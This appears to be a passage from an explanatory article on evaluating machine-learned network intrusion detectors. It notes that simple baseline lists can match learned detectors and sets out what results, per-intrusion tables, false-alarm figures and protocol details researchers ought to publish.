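Simple controls often do well. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, a list of the program names and file paths seen in training matched or beat the selected learned detectors on key measures across four datasets. Those detectors analyse activity on computers rather than network traffic, but a list of the ports seen in training could easily do as well against a learned network classifier.

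### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per intrusion, including those the detector missed. Each row should give the malware family and its date, the stages the recording covers, the times of the first malicious flow and the first correct alert, and whether theft or encryption had begun before that alert. Readers can then recalculate every intrusion-level score and check whether one family accounts for most of the detections.

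For false alarms, readers need the raw count, the hours of benign traffic, the number of computers and the rule for merging alerts. They also need the base rate alongside any precision or F1 score. Campos also asks for recall by attack type and the number of separate campaigns. Results at several thresholds, like those Isidoro Román published for the Wednesday test, are helpful if the report shows which threshold was fixed in advance.

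The report must also state:

- the flow exporter, its version and its timeouts;
- which flows count as malicious, and who decided that and when;
- the features, the training captures and the date of the freeze;
- how the team set the threshold, and on which traffic;
- the results of every trained version and every control, including the unfavourable ones;
- anything the team changed after opening the test data.

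García and colleagues also proposed that researchers add their detector's predictions as a new column in the shared, labelled flow file and publish it, which few teams would find difficult. Anyone could then apply a different metric, correct a wrong label or compare two detectors flow by flow, even if the detectors themselves stay private.
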